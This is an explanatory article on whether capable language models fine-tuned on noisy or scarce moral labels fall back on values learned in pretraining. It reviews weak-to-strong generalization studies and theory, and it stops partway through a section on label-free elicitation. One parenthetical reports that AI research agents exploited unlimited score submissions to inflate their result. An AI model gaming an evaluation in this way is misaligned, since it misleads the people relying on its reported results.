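# Do strong models fall back on pretraining values when moral labels are weak?

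## What is the hypothesis, and in what setting does it arise?

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a large language model learns to predict text. Most of that text was written for other purposes, such as forum arguments, novels, news reports and advice columns. This produces a base model, which can continue a document but has not been trained to follow instructions or act as an assistant. Developers then fine-tune the base model by training it further on a much smaller set of labelled examples or demonstrations. Fine-tuning on examples about right and wrong is one way to try to give the model particular values.

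The hypothesis is that when those moral labels are noisy, scarce or ambiguous, a capable model may keep answering from the many moral judgments it absorbed in pretraining, because the labels may not point clearly enough to anything else. This could easily be mistaken for success, since the model may well score higher on a moral benchmark than the supervisor that labelled its examples. Someone reading the score would conclude that the model had learned to avoid the supervisor's mistakes, when in part it had only agreed with the majority view on the web.

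### Weak supervisors and strong students

The experimental setting comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023). A team at OpenAI wanted to study people supervising models more capable than themselves, a problem that had barely arisen yet, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor. Their procedure has three steps.

1. They fine-tune a small model on a benchmark's reference labels, the labels that count as correct there. This model is the weak supervisor.
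2. The supervisor labels examples that it did not train on, and the researchers fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the strong student, on those labels, mistakes included.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on reference labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, a rough measure of what the student could do with good supervision.

Training rewards the student for matching its supervisor, even where the supervisor is wrong. But in almost every pairing of base models from the GPT-4 family, the student ended up more accurate than its supervisor, a result called weak-to-strong generalization. Across 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half the gap between its supervisor and the ceiling when the supervisor was a model at the level of GPT-2. On the data behind ChatGPT's reward models, which predict which of two replies a person would prefer, students usually closed only about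 a tenth of the gap.

"Distance closed" has a standard measure, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student accuracy} - \text{supervisor accuracy}}{\text{ceiling accuracy} - \text{supervisor accuracy}}$$

If a supervisor scores 70%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 86%, the student has gained 16 of a possible 20 points, so PGR is 0.8. PGR would be 0 if the student reproduced its supervisor's answers exactly and 1 if it reached the ceiling.

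The research has moved on a good deal since 2023. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, report that two of them spent a week tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of nine AI agents then got to 0.97 in five days. (The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some of them exploited this, so the 0.97 probably flatters the methods a little.)

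PGR can also fall below 0, and it has done so on moral labels. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (Guo and Yang, 2024) used the commonsense portion of ETHICS, a benchmark of short everyday scenarios with moral labels. One supervisor, Llama 2 7B, scored 79.0%. Its student, Llama 3 8B, scored 60.5% after training, against a ceiling of 86.5%, for a PGR of about −2.4. Plain training on weak labels left the student below its supervisor in all four of the paper's pairings.

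The 60.5% is hard to interpret. If the student had faithfully imitated its supervisor, it would have scored about 79%, so it did not simply copy. It might have stayed close to where it started. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) measured a close relative, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, at 65% on commonsense items from the same benchmark with no training. Or the noisy labels might have damaged it. When Guo and Yang kept only the half of the examples on which the supervisor answered most consistently, the same student reached 80.9%.

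PGR compares the student with its supervisor and with the ceiling, but not with the student's own performance before training. Suppose the student in the worked case would have scored 85% from a well-chosen prompt, with no weak labels. PGR would still be 0.8, even though the labels added only one point. Burns and colleagues tested prompting on seven tasks, three of them from ETHICS. For their largest models, a prompt with five correctly labelled examples was competitive with fine-tuning on many of the tasks. However, they report only averages across the seven, and elsewhere they replace the dataset names with numbers. Readers outside the project therefore can't tell from the plots how the models performed on the four ETHICS tasks among the 22 language tasks.

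A replication by the open-source research group EleutherAI does not supply the missing evidence. On three of the ETHICS datasets, the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model all scored almost perfectly, so there was no gap between supervisor and ceiling for the student to recover.

### Where the gain comes from

Burns and colleagues informally explained why a student should beat its supervisor. The supervisor only has to bring out a concept that is already salient to the student, meaning one the student applies readily without being taught.

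There is now fairly direct evidence that the gain comes from pretraining. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took snapshots of two models during pretraining, 154 of Pythia 6.9B and 317 of OLMo 7B, and trained each snapshot on labels from a much smaller supervisor. The labels indicated which of two replies was more helpful or more harmless, which is about as close to moral supervision as this literature usually gets. Early snapshots (roughly the first 15 for Pythia) did not outperform the supervisor. Later ones did, and then the improvement levelled off. The researchers froze each snapshot and trained only a linear classifier on top of it, so the student could use only distinctions already learned in pretraining, and some dependence on pretraining was built into the design. The result still supports the idea that the student's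 advantage comes from before fine-tuning, but it does not show what that advantage consists of.

A student model could outperform its supervisor by drawing on ordinary knowledge it already has. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% after learning from a supervisor with 70%. It explores complementary knowledge as an explanation. The two models are right about different things, so combining what they know can give better results than either achieves alone. This improvement is not suspicious when someone can check the answers.

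*Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), a discussion post that shares its title with the OpenAI paper, argues that if the method works by tuning a model towards the closest thing in its pretraining data, its results should be roughly limited to the best of what that data contains. The closest thing may be a correct solution for a school mathematics problem, but for a question about whether to report a friend who cheats on benefits, it may be whatever people mostly wrote about such friends.

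### What changes when the labels concern morals

A computer can find the best move in a chess puzzle, but there is no comparable way to check the answer to a moral question. The reference labels on a moral benchmark are usually majority votes of annotators, so "accuracy" means agreement with those annotators. Careful users of the benchmarks acknowledge this. For example, *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026), a study of how models' moral answers shift under social pressure, treats the ETHICS labels as an "operational normative reference" and explicitly avoids calling them objective moral truth.

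Burns and colleagues did not intend the original setup to settle hard philosophical questions about human values. One assumption behind their plan is that nobody needs to solve these questions before aligning a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe. That may be reasonable for their purpose, but anyone who uses the setup to study moral learning has to explain what counts as a mistake.

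Moral labels can be weak in four different ways, and a student might respond differently to each.

The simplest errors are random, as when a tired annotator clicks the wrong button. They follow no pattern for the student to learn, so they tend to cancel out with enough examples.

Systematic error follows a rule, and the student can learn the rule. A supervisor might condemn every story that contains the word "lied", whatever the circumstances. Burns and colleagues compared systematic and random error in a small experiment on science questions. In one version, the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce its mistakes perfectly and hardly improved on it. In the other, they flipped correct labels at random until the labels were exactly as inaccurate as before, and the student did substantially better than its labels. Li and Cai (2026),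 in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a more general result for linear learners, which are much simpler than language models. The student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in each of two cases, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a rather poor guide to what its student will learn.

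Disagreement among annotators is a different kind of problem, because it may involve no error. DICES-990, one of the datasets in *Labels have Human Values* (2026), contains 990 conversations, each rated by 60 people as safe, unsafe or somewhere in between. Reducing those ratings to one majority label makes a conversation that split the raters 31 to 29 look the same as one on which they all agreed. Alizadeh and colleagues say good moral labels are hard to get because annotators disagree and because norms differ between societies and change over time.

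Labels can also be weak because there are too few of them to single out one principle, even if every label is accurate and deliberate. Fifty judgments about broken promises fit a rule against causing disappointment about as well as they fit a rule about keeping one's word, and they provide almost no evidence about whether eating animals is wrong. The student has to rely on something other than the labels to settle these questions.

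The hypothesis is most plausible when labels are scarce or their errors are random, because such labels underdetermine the answer, and least plausible when the errors are systematic and easy for the student to learn.

### Three claims

The hypothesis consists of three claims, and any one of them could be false even if the other two were true.

1. Weak labels leave the student near its prior, that is, near the answers it would have tended to give before fine-tuning.
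2. That prior favours web-prevalent values, the moral and political positions that appear most often in the web text used for pretraining.
3. Measured gains over the supervisor partly reflect this. The student scores higher because its prior agrees with the annotators' majority, and not only because it judges better.

The hypothesis makes three claims that could fail separately. A student could stay near its prior even if that prior had little to do with majority opinion. Base models imitate many kinds of document, and the most frequent position in the data may not be the one a model gives when someone asks a moral question. Or the prior could lean heavily towards values common on the web, and a modest set of labels could still override it. Even if the student did fall back on majority values, its higher score might come from something else, such as reading long scenarios more carefully than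 a small model can. No published experiment appears to test all three claims on the same models, so the evidence has to come from separate studies.

The AI agents of Wen and colleagues devised a method that deliberately falls back on the base model's preferences when labels are weak. It estimates how reliable the supervisor's label is for each example, then combines that label with the base model's own preference by Bayes' rule. Where the supervisor seems unreliable, the corrected label reverts to the base model's preference. The method reached a PGR of 0.78 on chat preferences, so relying on the prior can raise scores, at least where the prior and the reference labels agree. But when the researchers tried it on a large production model, the gain was half a point, within the noise, because the base model's preferences, as they measured them, were too faint to correct many labels. The fallback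 therefore requires a fairly definite prior. These results do not show that ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels also leaves the student near its prior.

Reversion, the behaviour in question, occurs when the student answers according to values common in its pretraining text where the supervisor intended something else. It differs from rebound, in which fine-tuning changes the model and later training moves it back towards its pretrained behaviour. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term rebound. The two terms are easy to confuse because *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes rebound by saying that aligned models "revert".

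### The rival prediction

The main alternative is that the student copies its supervisor, including its errors. Training rewards this imitation, so in a sense it is the default, and reversion needs explaining. Burns and colleagues found a fair amount of imitation. Their students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which can happen only if the students share some of the mistakes. When the two models differed greatly in size, the student's accuracy often rose at first, then fell before the end of the first pass through the training data as the student began to fit the supervisor's errors.

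However, they also found that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did. If that trend held for moral labels, imitation would matter less as models improved, and reversion might matter more. But the researchers warn against relying on this trend. Their students had seldom seen the characteristic mistakes of small language models, whereas pretraining text is full of human opinion, so a future model may be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say. This concern applies especially to moral labels. A model that has read many arguments between strict and lenient people might need only a few labels to work out which sort of person is labelling, and could then imitate that person well.

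The two predictions differ in everyday cases like this one. A woman tells her grandmother that she loves the scarf her grandmother knitted, though she thinks it is ugly. The supervisor has labelled a few hundred other stories, some carelessly, and has tended to mark lies as wrong even when they are kind. Suppose that most people who write about such lies online see no harm in them, and that most of the benchmark's annotators agree. A student that imitates its supervisor will answer that the woman did wrong, while one that reverts to its pretraining values will answer that she did nothing wrong and will outscore its supervisor on this question.

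Whether that is an improvement depends on who the supervisor was. If it was a small model that relied on the word "lied", the student has corrected a crude mistake. If it was a person who sincerely believes that one should not lie even to be kind, the student has failed to learn the value it was being taught. Both supervisors could give the same labels, in which case the student's answer and the PGR would also be the same. A story about stealing a colleague's wallet would not help either, because stealing is wrong by both the supervisor's values and those in web text, so imitation and reversion predict the same answer. An experiment can distinguish the two only on questions where those values differ, and only if the experimenter has written down beforehand what the supervisor meant.

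## Why would noisy labels leave a model with the values it already had?

When a supervisor labels a few hundred stories, some of them carelessly, the labels are evidence of the supervisor's values, but the errors make that evidence less clear. The first of the hypothesis's three claims is that a student model trained on such labels stays close to the answers it would have given without them. A reasonable statistical argument supports this claim, though it covers fewer cases than one might expect.

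EleutherAI sketched the argument in Bayesian terms, in which a learner starts with prior odds on competing explanations and updates them with data. The weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rough heuristics than for the correct answers, but a pretrained student starts with a higher prior on the correct answers. On a moral question, the rule with the high prior may simply be the one most common in web text, whether or not the supervisor shares it.

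### Two rules and a careless supervisor

In the example of the grandmother's scarf, the web-prevalent rule allows a kind lie and the supervisor's intended rule forbids it. Suppose the student begins with odds of 100 to 1 (an invented figure) in favour of the web-prevalent rule. The supervisor labels by the intended rule, but a fraction *e* of the labels, the flip rate, are flipped at random.

A label on the stolen-wallet story leaves the odds at 100 to 1, since both rules condemn the theft. Only the kind lies count. If the labels come from the intended rule, a kind lie gets the label "wrong" with probability 1 − *e*. If they come from the web-prevalent rule, "wrong" appears only by accident, with probability *e*. Each "wrong" therefore multiplies the odds for the intended rule by (1 − *e*)/*e*, and each "fine" divides them by the same amount. The supervisor really does follow the intended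 rule, so "wrong" turns up a fraction 1 − *e* of the time, and the average shift in the logarithm of the odds is

$$(1-e)\ln\frac{1-e}{e} \;-\; e\ln\frac{1-e}{e} \;=\; (1-2e)\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$$

The intended rule reaches even odds once the log odds have shifted in its favor by ln 100, or about 4.6. Dividing 4.6 by the average shift gives the number of kind lies required. The last column of the table assumes that one label in 20 concerns a story on which the two rules differ.

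| Flip rate | Average shift per kind lie | Kind lies needed for even odds | Labels needed in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 3 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 6 | 110 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 14 | 270 |
| 0.4 | 0.081 | 57 | 1,140 |
| 0.45 | 0.020 | 230 | 4,600 |

At a flip rate of 0.4, the supervisor will call about 34 of 57 kind lies wrong and 23 fine. Each of the 11 surplus "wrong" labels shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5, for a total factor of 86, which is close to the 100 required. After only 20 kind lies, or some 400 labels, the odds are still around 20 to 1 for the web-prevalent rule, so a student that answers by the more probable rule will still answer that the woman did nothing wrong. These figures are averages, and after 57 kind lies, ordinary chance variation could leave the odds at 20 to 1 in favor of either rule.

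The number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the prior odds, so a student that started at 10,000 to 1 would need only twice as many. Noise matters more as the flip rate approaches 0.5. Going from 0.4 to 0.45 halves the supervisor's edge over chance and quadruples the labels needed. But the share of labels that bear on the disputed question is probably the main concern. If only one label in a thousand concerned a kind lie, the student would need about 2,600 labels at a flip rate of 0.1 and 57,000 at 0.4. A big moral dataset made up mostly of uncontroversial stories could therefore barely change the student's view on a controversial question.

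The calculation assumes that the flips are independent, that every story has the same flip rate and that the student knows the rate. The last assumption is a small one, since the student could estimate the rate from stories like the stolen wallet. The calculation also makes the larger assumption that fine-tuning resembles Bayesian updating. Finally, it considers only two rules and omits the one that fits a weak supervisor's labels best.

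### The supervisor's own mistakes as a third rule

Random flips describe a tired person's labelling errors fairly well but a small model's poorly. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point out that when the supervisor is a model, no random process corrupts its labels. Some examples get the wrong label, and would get it every time. So there is always a third candidate, the supervisor's actual behaviour, which fits every label.

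Consider the small model from the previous section, which condemns any story containing the word "lied". The intended rule has to treat each of its errors as an accident, while the word rule predicts all of them. If a fraction *e* of the labels are errors, the word rule gains on the intended rule by an average of

$$e\ln\frac{1}{e} + (1-e)\ln\frac{1}{1-e}$$

per label. Every label counts here, including the ones on which the intended and web-prevalent rules agree. Suppose the word rule starts a million to one behind the intended rule. It draws level after about 43 labels if a tenth of them are errors, and after about 21 if four-tenths are. More errors make it catch up faster, because each one is another coincidence for the intended rule to explain away.

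A more intricate pattern of mistakes would have prior odds much worse than a million to one against it, and a student might never find it. But the prior gives very little protection against a simple pattern. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding a sentence stating the supervisor's verdict to every prompt, so that the student could imitate the supervisor by reading it. Average PGR fell to 0.002, from about 0.2 on the original tasks. In another test, they started with correct labels and flipped those on the longest examples, matching the overall accuracy of a real weak supervisor. The students began fitting these errors much sooner than they fitted a real weak model's errors.

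They also tried a mixture, adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor that the student could imitate perfectly. The student recovered to roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the flips, which means it filtered out the random errors and kept the patterned ones. A student that handled moral labels this way would end up with the supervisor's habits, and its pretraining values would have little effect on the result.

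### Why some mistakes are hard to copy

Lang and colleagues explain when a student will fail to learn a supervisor's mistakes, even if they follow a pattern. Their argument concerns neighbouring inputs, which for text can mean paraphrases. It applies if the student usually gives the same answer to a passage and its paraphrase, and if many of the passages the supervisor gets wrong have paraphrases it gets right. Copying the supervisor's mistake on a passage would then usually make the student contradict the supervisor on the paraphrases, which would raise the training loss by more than copying the mistake lowers it.

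They call this property expansion and measure it with a number *c*, which is larger when more of the mislabelled examples have correctly labelled neighbours. With a supervisor error rate of α, and under some conditions on the student, their bound has the form

$$\text{student's error} \;\le\; \text{its disagreement with the labels} \;+\; \alpha\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\right) \;+\; \text{a penalty for inconsistency}$$

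where the penalty grows with the share of examples on which the student treats neighbours differently. Without expansion, the best one can say is that the student's error is at most its disagreement with the labels plus α. When *c* exceeds two-thirds, the α term turns negative, and the student can be guaranteed a lower error rate than its supervisor's.

Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews with a crude supervisor. It labeled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if it occurred less often, and gave no label if they tied. The student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained sentence encoder. On negative reviews, the measured expansion was 0.85. The supervisor was wrong on 11% of them, and the student on 4% in the worst of five runs. On positive reviews, expansion was only 0.50. The supervisor was wrong on 33%, and the student did no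 better, at 35%. The theory predicted correction only for the negative reviews. The correction depends on what the student learned in pretraining, because a student that only counted words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible" and reproduce the supervisor exactly.

Applying the argument to the scarf example gives an awkward result for the hypothesis. The supervisor that reacts to the word "lied" will condemn one telling of the story and excuse another in which the woman "said she loved it". A student that treats the two tellings alike can't copy that pattern. But a person who sincerely objects to kind lies will condemn both, so the student can fit their labels consistently, even though the majority of annotators would count both labels as errors. On this account, a student should correct a crude supervisor and learn from a principled one, which is what we would want. The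 student would revert to its pretraining values only for some other reason, such as having too few labels, or labels so careless that even the principled person's verdicts differ between tellings.

### Early and late in training

Fine-tuning uses gradient descent, which does not compute odds. Yao and colleagues, whose experiments on pretraining snapshots supported the link between pretraining and the student's gains, also developed a mathematical model of fine-tuning. In their model, a concept is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and the correct answer for an input depends on how far the input lies along that direction. The supervisor uses a slightly wrong direction, and the student has to find the right one from the supervisor's answers.

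If the student starts from a random direction, it learns essentially nothing, even from correct labels. To represent pretraining, the researchers use principal component analysis, a standard technique that picks out the direction along which unlabelled data vary most. When that direction lies close enough to the target, fine-tuning on weak labels pulls the student closer still. Write *D*₀ for the squared distance at the edge of the region where this works, and *D*∞ for a floor that depends partly on the supervisor's bias. In the limit of many dimensions, after *T* steps the student's expected squared distance from the target is at most

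$$r^{T} D_0 + \left(1-r^{T}\right) D_\infty$$

where *r* is slightly less than 1. As training goes on, the weight shifts from *D*₀ to the floor. The student improves and then levels off.

A third phase appears only in their simulations, and they do not prove that it must occur. In runs of 2,000 steps, students with a good starting point quickly outperformed the supervisor, remained better for a while and then slowly returned towards the supervisor's error as they fitted its bias.

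Principal component analysis finds an axis in the data but doesn't determine which end is positive. In the theoretical model, the weak labels settle that first, and fine-tuning then adjusts the direction. Something similar may happen with moral labels. Pretraining could give the student a strong distinction between acts that people condemn and acts that they excuse, and the student would use the first labels mainly to learn which of the two to call "wrong". A supervisor whose values differ greatly from that distinction would be in a worse position, since the theorem gives no guarantee when the starting direction is far from the target.

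Another theoretical paper, Moniri and Hassani's *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), separates the roles of labels and pretraining more sharply. It studies small neural networks on a task with an easy component, specific to that task, and a hard component that many tasks share. The weak teacher can't learn the hard component. The student learns the easy one from the teacher's labels and keeps the hard one from its own pretraining. In moral terms, a few labelled stories might teach a student to judge the narrator and answer with a single word, while leaving its idea of wrongdoing unchanged. This could happen even without noise in the labels, if the supervisor had nothing to teach about the harder part.

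The length of training therefore matters. Burns and colleagues estimated how much their students lost by training too long, using the correct labels to pick the best moment to stop. On the language tasks, this raised PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with a fairer method that used only agreement with held-out weak labels. On ChatGPT's preference data, the gain was about 5 points. Stopping this way isn't possible in practice, because it requires the correct labels that the supervisor is supposed to lack.

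Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* that a student's error can differ from its supervisor's only by an amount that shrinks as the two models come to agree. With unlimited data and a perfect fit to the weak labels, the student performs exactly as well as its supervisor, regardless of what it believed beforehand.

Actual experiments stop far short of that limit. Burns and colleagues made two passes through the data on language tasks and one on preference data. A good starting point matters most this early in training, so the hypothesis is most likely to hold under ordinary practice and least likely to hold under long training on a large set of consistently biased labels. Random errors are less harmful over a long run. When Burns and colleagues flipped labels at random, students often kept improving until training ended.

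### Larger students agree less with the supervisor's errors

Larger students tend to copy fewer of their supervisors' errors. This is what one would expect if a strong prior protects a student from bad labels, since larger models generally learn more in pretraining. Burns and colleagues found the same trend when they used the student's probabilities instead of its final answers. The result was still surprising, because the larger students also had more capacity to imitate.

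A more mundane explanation is also possible: one language model's errors may be hard for another to reproduce. Burns and colleagues cite earlier work on distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher model's outputs. Students in that work failed to match their teachers closely even when they were large enough to do so. If this is the reason for the trend, the trend is little evidence of how strongly a student's prior influences it.

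Burns and colleagues also added random errors to the weak labels, presumably to make the supervisor harder to imitate. The students imitated it less closely, especially early in training, but their final accuracy did not improve. If noise reliably made students fall back on better answers of their own, we would expect at least a small gain in accuracy.

### A training method that rewards conviction

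Burns and colleagues got much further by changing what they rewarded. Their auxiliary confidence loss gives the student credit for matching the supervisor and also for being sure of itself:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\, f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\, \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a prediction that differs from its target, and *f*(*x*) and *f*<sub>w</sub>(*x*) are the probabilities that the student and supervisor give to an answer. The student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1 at a threshold *t*, is *f̂*<sub>t</sub>(*x*). The weight on this rounded prediction is α (a different quantity from the error rate above), which starts at zero, so the student at first learns only from the supervisor. Over the first fifth of training, α rises to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

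The formula amounts to training the student on a blend of the supervisor's prediction and the student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose the supervisor gives a probability of 0.8 that the woman with the scarf did wrong, and the student gives 0.3. With the threshold at 0.5, the student's prediction rounds down to 0. With α at 0.75, the new target is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2. Training therefore moves the student from 0.3 toward 0.2, further from the supervisor's 0.8.

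On a science question this often helps, because a capable model tends to be right when it is confident. The loss was meant to help the student learn what the supervisor intended without copying its mistakes. On the scarf question, though, the student's confidence may reflect only how one-sided its pretraining text is about kind lies. The formula discounts the supervisor's considered opinions as well as its mistakes whenever the student already leans the other way, so on moral questions it rewards the student for keeping its existing convictions. Of all the methods discussed here, this one is the most likely to produce reversion, because it is designed to favor the student's confident answers over the supervisor's labels.

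The threshold adds a smaller bias. Burns and colleagues reset it for each batch so that exactly half the student's rounded predictions were 1, which suited their balanced datasets. If a strict supervisor condemned 70% of the same stories, still only half the rounded predictions would be condemnations.

With this loss, median PGR on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. For smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than plain training. EleutherAI tested it on a student with 8 billion parameters and saw an improvement on 16 of 21 datasets, too few to rule out chance (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another).

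EleutherAI also tried relying on the student's prior more directly. They used the trained student to relabel its own training data, trained a fresh copy on the new labels, and did this twice. Performance did not consistently improve. They say that after many rounds the student might converge on whatever function is most salient to it, even if it is unrelated to the original task. For a moral task, that function could be the average opinion on the web.

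### Do noisy labels leave a student where it started?

The theories all allow for reversion under some conditions. Fine-tuning experiments outside morality give some idea of whether noise in fact keeps a model near its starting point. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a model of about 395 million parameters to sort messages, for instance by which department should handle a support request. It answered 69.4% of test items correctly before fine-tuning and 86.9% after training on 2,818 clean examples. They then corrupted some of the training labels.

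| Labels corrupted | Kind of error | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | random | −0.2 |
| 20% | random | −3.4 |
| 40% | random | −8.7 |
| 20% | systematic | −7.4 |

For the systematic errors, the researchers replaced each label they chose to corrupt with the wrong option that cleanly trained models most often confused with the right one. At the same error rate, this did more than twice as much damage as random error. That agrees with the theory, although each figure comes from a single run on synthetic messages. The systematic errors also differed from the random ones in two ways, because they were concentrated on one wrong option and that option was easy to confuse with the right one. The researchers did not test a fixed but arbitrary wrong option, which would have separated the two effects.

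The model stayed closer to its starting score when trained on a small set of accurate labels than on a large set of noisy ones. With 40% of its labels wrong, it still scored about 78%, nearly nine points above its starting score. With 143 clean examples, it reached only 74.3%. The smaller dataset also meant fewer training steps, 12 against 160, which might explain part of the difference. But training on the small dataset for as many steps as on the full one added just 1.9 points, which could have been chance.

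Heavy noise can also make a model score worse than it did before fine-tuning. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes experiments that trained three pretrained models to tell positive reviews from negative ones with 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels flipped. Qwen2, with half a billion parameters, scored 70.0% before fine-tuning and 94.4% after training on clean labels, but 57.7% after training with 40% of labels flipped. If noise had returned the model to its earlier answers, it would have scored about 70%. The much larger Llama 2 7B still reached 85.1% at the same flip rate. It had scored 1.1% before fine-tuning, presumably because it did not yet answer in the required form, so its final score can't reflect a return to earlier answers either.

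Artificial noise of this kind may be unusually easy to withstand. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a 2022 study by Zhu and colleagues in which BERT, an early pretrained language model, performed well despite synthetic label errors but substantially worse with realistic ones that depended on the content of each example. Errors in careless moral labels probably depend on content too, since people make more mistakes on stories that are long, confusing or morally borderline.

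Burns and colleagues also found that, on chess puzzles, some strong students trained on labels from very weak supervisors did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning. These students could already give good answers after pretraining, and training on the weak labels made them less likely to do so.

What a student can fall back on also depends on how it is set up. In their f-divergence experiments, Yao and colleagues attached a new output layer to GPT-2 models and trained them to judge which replies were harmless or helpful. Inverting half the weak labels left them with almost no information. Students trained with ordinary cross-entropy scored between 50% and 56% on helpfulness, which is about chance, but between 31% and 40% on harmlessness. Scores that far below half suggest the students could tell harmless replies from harmful ones fairly well but had the two the wrong way round. Pretraining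 had supplied the distinction, but with a new output layer the student had no earlier judgments to return to, and the labels were too noisy to teach it which replies were harmless.

A fair test of the first claim would therefore start with a model that already gives definite moral answers and compare its answer to each story before and after noisy training. Khan and Misri ran a similar test on their message sorter. They found that 13.9% of decisions changed under systematic noise, compared with 9.5% between two clean runs. But they used the cleanly trained model as the baseline, and reversion would show up only in a comparison with the model before fine-tuning.

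## What decides which moral concept the model falls back on?

A base model trained on much of the web can apply many moral standards. Given the story of the grandmother's scarf, it can write a strict moralist's verdict or a lenient advice columnist's, and it can probably predict what most people online would say. If training on weak labels changes a student model little, its answers will depend on which standard it applies when nobody has specified one. Burns and colleagues thought salience mattered here, but they used the word loosely and listed a good definition of it as an open question. Researchers now measure salience in several ways, which can give quite different results for the same model.

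### Measuring salience

The simplest measure is zero-shot accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right from a plain prompt with no worked examples. A high score is good evidence that a concept is salient, but a low score is harder to interpret, because a base model may understand the concept and still not recognise what the prompt asks for. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, report that Llama 3 base models scored about 60% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 48% at judging solutions to school mathematics problems. After training on labels they had generated themselves, the models scored 90.9% and 77.0%. They evidently already had most of the understanding, which the plain prompt had not elicited.

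A second measure uses a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the numbers a model computes internally (its activations) while the model stays fixed. If the probe can separate right answers from wrong ones, the model represents the distinction in a simple form. Burns and colleagues tried this in 2023 on a subset of their language tasks. Probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy, against 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels. When they fine-tuned the model on weak labels before training the probe on correct ones, accuracy rose to 78%, closing 60% of the gap between the first probe and full fine-tuning. Training on weak labels had made the correct concept easier to read from the model's activations.

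This kind of probe needs correct labels, so whoever supplies them has to choose the moral concept in advance. A probe trained on the view that kind lies are wrong might work as well as one trained on the view that they are acceptable. That would show that the model can represent both views, but not which one it would apply by default.

Mutual predictability is closer to the measure needed to test the hypothesis. It measures how well a model can predict each label in a set from all the others. It is high when the labels follow a single concept the model knows. Researchers can use it to compare two rival sets of labels for the same stories without deciding which set is correct.

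### What a probe finds without labels

Before anyone used mutual predictability for this, researchers had tried to find a model's knowledge by training probes with no labels at all. The best-known method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), shows the model each question twice, once ending in "yes" and once in "no". The probe assigns the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training minimises

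$$\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+,\,p^-)^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is small when one of them is close to zero. The hope was that few things in a model besides knowledge would be this consistent.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions fits equally well. If a feature *h* is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, setting $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$ makes both terms exactly zero. The features that fit include "this act is wrong", "most people online would call this act wrong" and "this story mentions a grandmother". Which one the probe learns depends on what is most prominent in the activations.

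Their experiments showed how easily probes trained without labels can pick up the wrong feature. When they gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, a set of film reviews, such probes classified the reviews well. They then added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. On these altered prompts, the probes' accuracy fell to chance, and many of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

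In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion of the review, positive or negative, attributed to someone called Alice. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end of the prompt. A third experiment never stated Alice's view of the item being classified. The prompt contained examples in which she answered correctly except on texts about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes reproduced her wrong answers about companies, though two simpler methods mostly did not.

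Farquhar and colleagues expect the difficulty to persist in later methods. Representing the beliefs of different political groups and cultures helps a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. This is a serious obstacle for moral questions because the supervisor's values and the majority's values are both coherent, so a method can't use consistency to distinguish them.

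### Labels that predict one another

Wen and colleagues tried to get around this with Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). The algorithm takes unlabelled examples and searches for the set of labels that scores highest according to the pretrained model. The researchers then fine-tune the model on those labels, or put them in its prompt as examples. The score for a labelled set *D* is

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples}\big) \;-\; I(D)$$

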